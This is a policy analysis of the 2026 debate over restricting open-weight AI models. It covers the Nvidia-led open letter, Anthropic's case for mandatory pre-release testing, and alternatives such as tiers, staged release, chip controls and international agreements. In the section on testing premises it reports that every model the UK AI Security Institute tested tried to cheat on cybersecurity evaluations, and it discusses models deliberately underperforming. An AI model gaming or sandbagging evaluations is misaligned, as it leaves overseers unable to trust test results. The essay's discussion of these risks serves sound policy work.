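On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories at launch, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and the list kept growing. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). PPC Land counts 77 signatories and dates them all to 24 July, which can't be right because they include Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in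 *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The letter's own page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 for 3 August.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give companies control over their own data. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They want the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They welcome testing but don't propose requiring any developer to pass a test before release.

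OpenAI's signature looked like a reversal. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Around the same time, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, OpenAI executive Dean Ball called such models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in better ones.

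OpenAI doesn't appear to have asked for a ban, however. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models, but the company had not spelled out what that framework would be. On 24 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see this", according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026). OpenAI signed the next day, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. The company changed its emphasis more than its policy, since wanting tests for powerful open models is compatible with opposing a ban.

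### Anthropic's position and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic did not sign. In a post on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders or makes safeguards easier to develop. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the danger, because the people who misuse the models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

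Amodei proposes three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He called mandatory testing "close to a consensus". That was too optimistic, because the White House framework that officials presented a week later was voluntary and left out open models.

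David Sacks was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his science and technology council. He accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect established companies from competition in the name of public safety. In March he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. He acknowledged that the company's motive might be ideological. By July he was writing that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", PPC Land reports.

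Sacks also distrusts voluntary schemes. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that in August he said a self-regulatory body like the one Bessent had proposed would be a "Trojan horse" that could lead to mandatory rules. This objection doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, which is openly mandatory.

In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to keep open-weight models available. The group cited benefits across many industries, including lower AI costs, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

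| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against restrictions | Sells the chips that run open and closed models |
| Microsoft | Against restrictions | Sells cloud services that can host open models |
| Replit | Against restrictions | Builds its product on other companies' models |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, wants a national framework | Sells closed models and wants few limits on what it can release |
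| Anthropic | Against a ban, for mandatory testing | Sells closed models that compete with free ones |
| David Sacks | Against controls on models | Made much of his fortune investing in technology companies |
| Business Software Alliance | For continued access | Represents software companies, which can use cheaper models in their products |

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) says she isn't "buying what any of these guys are saying", although she accepts that some of the concern is genuine. Nearly everyone in the dispute could profit from their own position, so motives are a poor guide to who is right.

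The charge of regulatory capture is partly about effects, though, which are easier to judge. Open-weight developers would find the same test harder to pass because they can't rely on filters and account checks. That would help Anthropic, but the difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk.

Other facts count against the charge. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. He also rejected a ban that would have protected his company much more directly. PPC Land repeats an anonymous source's claim that leading developers or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months, but doesn't name the developers. How much testing would favour large companies depends mostly on which models must be tested, who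 pays and how long the evaluators may take.

An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between a ban and an exemption. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

### Five premises for mandatory testing

The case for requiring a test before release rests on five premises.

1. Some models will have dangerous capabilities.

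Opponents can point out that there is little documented harm from open-weight chatbots, and that chatbots gave novices no detectable advantage in the 2025 laboratory trial. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests waiting for clearer evidence.

But that trial is weak evidence about newer models. By September 2026, one of Z.ai's open-weight models could reportedly build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Özcan and colleagues add that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The evidence for the premise is now good for hacking and weaker for biology.

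2. Nobody can rely on the safeguards in a published model.

One objection to restricting open weights is that safeguards on hosted models fail too. Gomes cites researchers who compromised the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model for less than $0.20 through the company's own fine-tuning service. In his view, restricting open weights would not fix this weakness.

Toh and Jain (2026) reply in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company can detect such an attack on its own service and cut off the customer. Nobody can do this for a downloaded copy. Data filtering is a better objection, because in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments it made dangerous biology much harder to teach back to a model. The premise is therefore too broad. It holds for refusal training, but filtering may make some biological risks acceptable. A developer that had filtered its data well could prove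 it with a mandatory test.

3. A developer can't undo a release.

The letter's signatories accept this, but supporters of open weights see permanence as an advantage, because a hospital, for example, could keep running a model it had downloaded even if the developer withdrew it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Engine, a lobby group for start-ups, says in *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* that the models were offline for almost three weeks and that the outage disrupted the organisations that used them.

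This permanence is a benefit when the model is safe, but it also means that releasing a dangerous model is a mistake that can't be corrected. Both sides therefore have reason to care about what happens before release.

4. Developers' own incentives aren't enough.

Some developers have been careful even though no law required it, as OpenAI was with gpt-oss and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. Lawsuits and bad publicity also give companies a reason to be cautious.

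Good behaviour by most companies doesn't protect anyone from a company that behaves badly, because people can download whichever model has the fewest safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In Casper and colleagues' survey, only one developer in ten reported tests of a modified model.

5. Tests can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

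This is the weakest premise. Test results can go out of date, and Toh and Jain argue that a result for the original model is weak evidence about its modified versions. According to Forlini, the UK AI Security Institute has also found that every model it has tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations.

Worst-case testing partly addresses this, because the evaluators modify the model themselves. Cheating to get a higher score may also matter less than it seems, since it would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A model that deliberately did badly would be a much bigger problem. Evaluators can also be wrong without any cheating, and overestimating and underestimating the danger both do harm.

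In an invented example, developers submit 200 capable models for testing over ten years, and 20 of them are dangerous. The test catches 16 of the dangerous models (80%) and misses four, but it also wrongly holds back 18 of the 180 safe ones (10%). Whether the test is worth using depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how much people lose without the safe ones. Holding back 18 useful models would be easy to accept if the worst case is a pandemic, but it may be too great a loss if the worst case is a flood of fraudulent emails.

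Delay is another drawback. Sacks warns in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead under an approval system like the one for medicines. A six-month test could use up all of that time, though a two-week test would use up little of it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules penalising open models would hand leadership in such models to other countries.

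Even if all five premises are true, a testing law works only on developers it can reach. If ten of the 20 dangerous models in the example come from companies that ignore the law, the test stops eight instead of 16. In a report carried by Webull, Sacks similarly says that restrictions would not stop Chinese developers from releasing comparable models.

The hard case for every proposal is a capable model whose developer works abroad, declines to have it tested and publishes the weights. Kimi K3 is the nearest real example, although British and American evaluators apparently tested it before its weights came out.

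### Tiers that depend on test results

Özcan and colleagues argue that a developer should release weights only if it has credible evidence that it can reduce the risks, regardless of how open its earlier models were. Less capable models could remain freely available, while the most capable might be offered only through a hosted service.

Toh and Jain describe how evaluators might sort models. Anyone could download models in Tier 1, which are for learning. Tier 2 is for research and development, and users of its more capable models might have to register and prove their identity. The weights of Tier 3 models, the most capable, would stay private. An evaluator would rate each model on four scales, and the highest rating would decide:

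$$\text{tier} = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\ T_{\text{autonomy}},\ T_{\text{domain}},\ T_{\text{use}})$$

Each $T$ value is the tier a model would be in based only on its abilities, independence, field or intended use. For example, offering a model to schools suggests Tier 1, but if the model could also run a serious cyberattack, its abilities would put it in Tier 3.

Autonomy is hard to rate from a model's weights alone. Toh and Jain use a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. But a user can connect a downloaded model to tools and let it work for days. Evaluators would put the model in too low a tier if they rated it without tools, but accounting for every possible tool might put most capable models in Tier 3.

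Developers would also find it hard to move a model out of the top tier. Toh and Jain say an open release should be judged by whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, which existing safeguards rarely do. In practice, developers could usually publish a model only if it lacked dangerous abilities.

Toh and Jain want independent bodies to assign the tiers, because companies that rate themselves have no outside check and laws change slowly. These bodies could put the foreign developer's model in Tier 3, but they couldn't stop its release. Governments could still forbid cloud companies to host unrated models, which would affect a model as large as K3 but have little effect on one that fits on a laptop.

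### Widening access in stages

Staged release controls how a single model reaches the public, rather than sorting different models into tiers. According to SmarterX, the company Thinking Machines Lab has proposed moving from a monitored hosted service to published weights in steps, taking each step only when the evidence supports it.

During the hosted stage, a developer can learn what people try to do with a model and which mistakes it makes in ordinary use. The developer learns much less about what people could do after modifying the model, because they don't yet have the weights. It therefore also needs to run worst-case tests before releasing them. It has to be willing to stop before that release, so fixing the publication date in advance, as Moonshot AI did with K3, defeats the purpose of releasing in stages.

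The foreign developer in the hard case could skip the stages. But it may want to host the model for a while before releasing the weights, to earn money or fix technical problems. Outside evaluators could use that time to test the model as ordinary customers, though they would have to work quickly and couldn't modify the weights. Even if the developer ignored their findings, they could warn banks and hospitals before criminals could download the model.

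### Control through computing hardware

Gomes would leave weights open and put the controls in the hardware that runs them. A chip with attestation produces a signed record of what it is running, so an inspector doesn't have to rely on the owner's word. Chips could also limit the computing power available to programs that lack such a record, or stop working in a country under sanctions. Gomes would combine these controls with safety tests, legal liability and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

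He expects that people would evade restrictions on models, and he hopes this would avoid that problem. A university in a poorer country could still download and adapt a model.

Chips would have difficulty catching harmful modification because it needs so little computing power. In the longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment, the researchers trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens. This takes about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, using the estimate $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. A data-centre processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in under nine hours. To catch a similar attack, a chip would have to record or limit jobs that take one processor less than a day, including a great deal of ordinary work. Companies that run models privately to protect confidential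 records might object to that much monitoring.

Gomes acknowledges that older chips and civil liberties are problems for hardware controls. Existing processors will work for years without the controls, and people could run the foreign developer's model on them. Hardware controls are more promising against large training runs, which need thousands of processors. They might let a government notice the developer's training run, but only if the developer's chips had the controls and someone could inspect the records.

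### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

American AI companies want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including distillation, without breaking competition law. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

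The exchange would let the companies share information about attackers and let businesses plan around the next American release. The Manhattan Institute also reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Regular American releases under permissive terms would make it easier for businesses to switch from Chinese models.

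The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away too much of a company's technology. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models that meet these conditions may be narrow. That range could disappear if Chinese open models became so capable that no equally good American model passed the evaluation. Congress would then have to choose between the release schedule and the safety test. A company that would lose its legal protection by missing a release would also have a strong reason to press the evaluators to pass its model.

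The exchange offers nothing to a foreign developer that doesn't need American antitrust protection. It might reduce dependence on the foreign model by persuading some customers to choose a tested American one instead, but a criminal would have no reason to switch.

### Export controls on weights and chips

Export controls on hosted models can take effect immediately, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed. They work badly for published weights, because putting a file on the internet exports it to everyone at once. To comply, a developer would have to check who was downloading the model. An article in Just Security says this would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about domestic misuse.

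The Biden administration avoided this problem in January 2025 with an export rule that covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights, as a post on the forum LessWrong explains. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. A second article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development could also backfire, because it would spread Chinese models further without slowing China down.

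An American rule on exporting weights wouldn't apply to a foreign developer's own work. The US government could instead try to keep that developer's model out of the country. According to PPC Land, officials considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials stopped this and several similar plans because they worried about the effect on innovation. The liability rule would give hosts a good reason to test models, but it wouldn't affect someone running a private copy.

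Controls on chips take effect before a model is released. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own production is limited. If he is right, the controls would delay the foreign developer's next model and give defenders more time. But they are imprecise as a safety measure, because they slow careful developers as much as careless ones. Their effect is also limited. Gomes points out that DeepSeek built R1 under severe chip restrictions, and smugglers have since moved large numbers of restricted processors. Once a model's weights are public, people can also run it on chips they already have.

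### A testing agreement that includes China

Amodei recognises that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks a limited agreement is possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological attacks.

The participating countries would need to agree on which models to test, what counts as a failure and who does the testing. Developers might refuse to hand unpublished weights to a foreign government for fear that it would copy them. Each country could instead test its own companies' models and share the results. These results would be easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones, because foreign evaluators can repeat the tests after release. They might discover a false result too late to prevent that model's release, but each government would know that others could expose false reports.

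Unlike the other proposals, an international agreement could stop the developer in the hard case before it published the model, because the developer's own government would enforce the test. The agreement would fail if the developer worked in a country that hadn't joined, or if the developer's government wanted the model released anyway.

An international agreement could most realistically start with biology, since an engineered virus could spread to the country that allowed the release. Governments have less reason to agree on hacking, because many of them use exploits against one another. Amodei's own programme could also make negotiations harder, because China would have to accept limits on its developers' releases while the United States withheld the chips those developers need.
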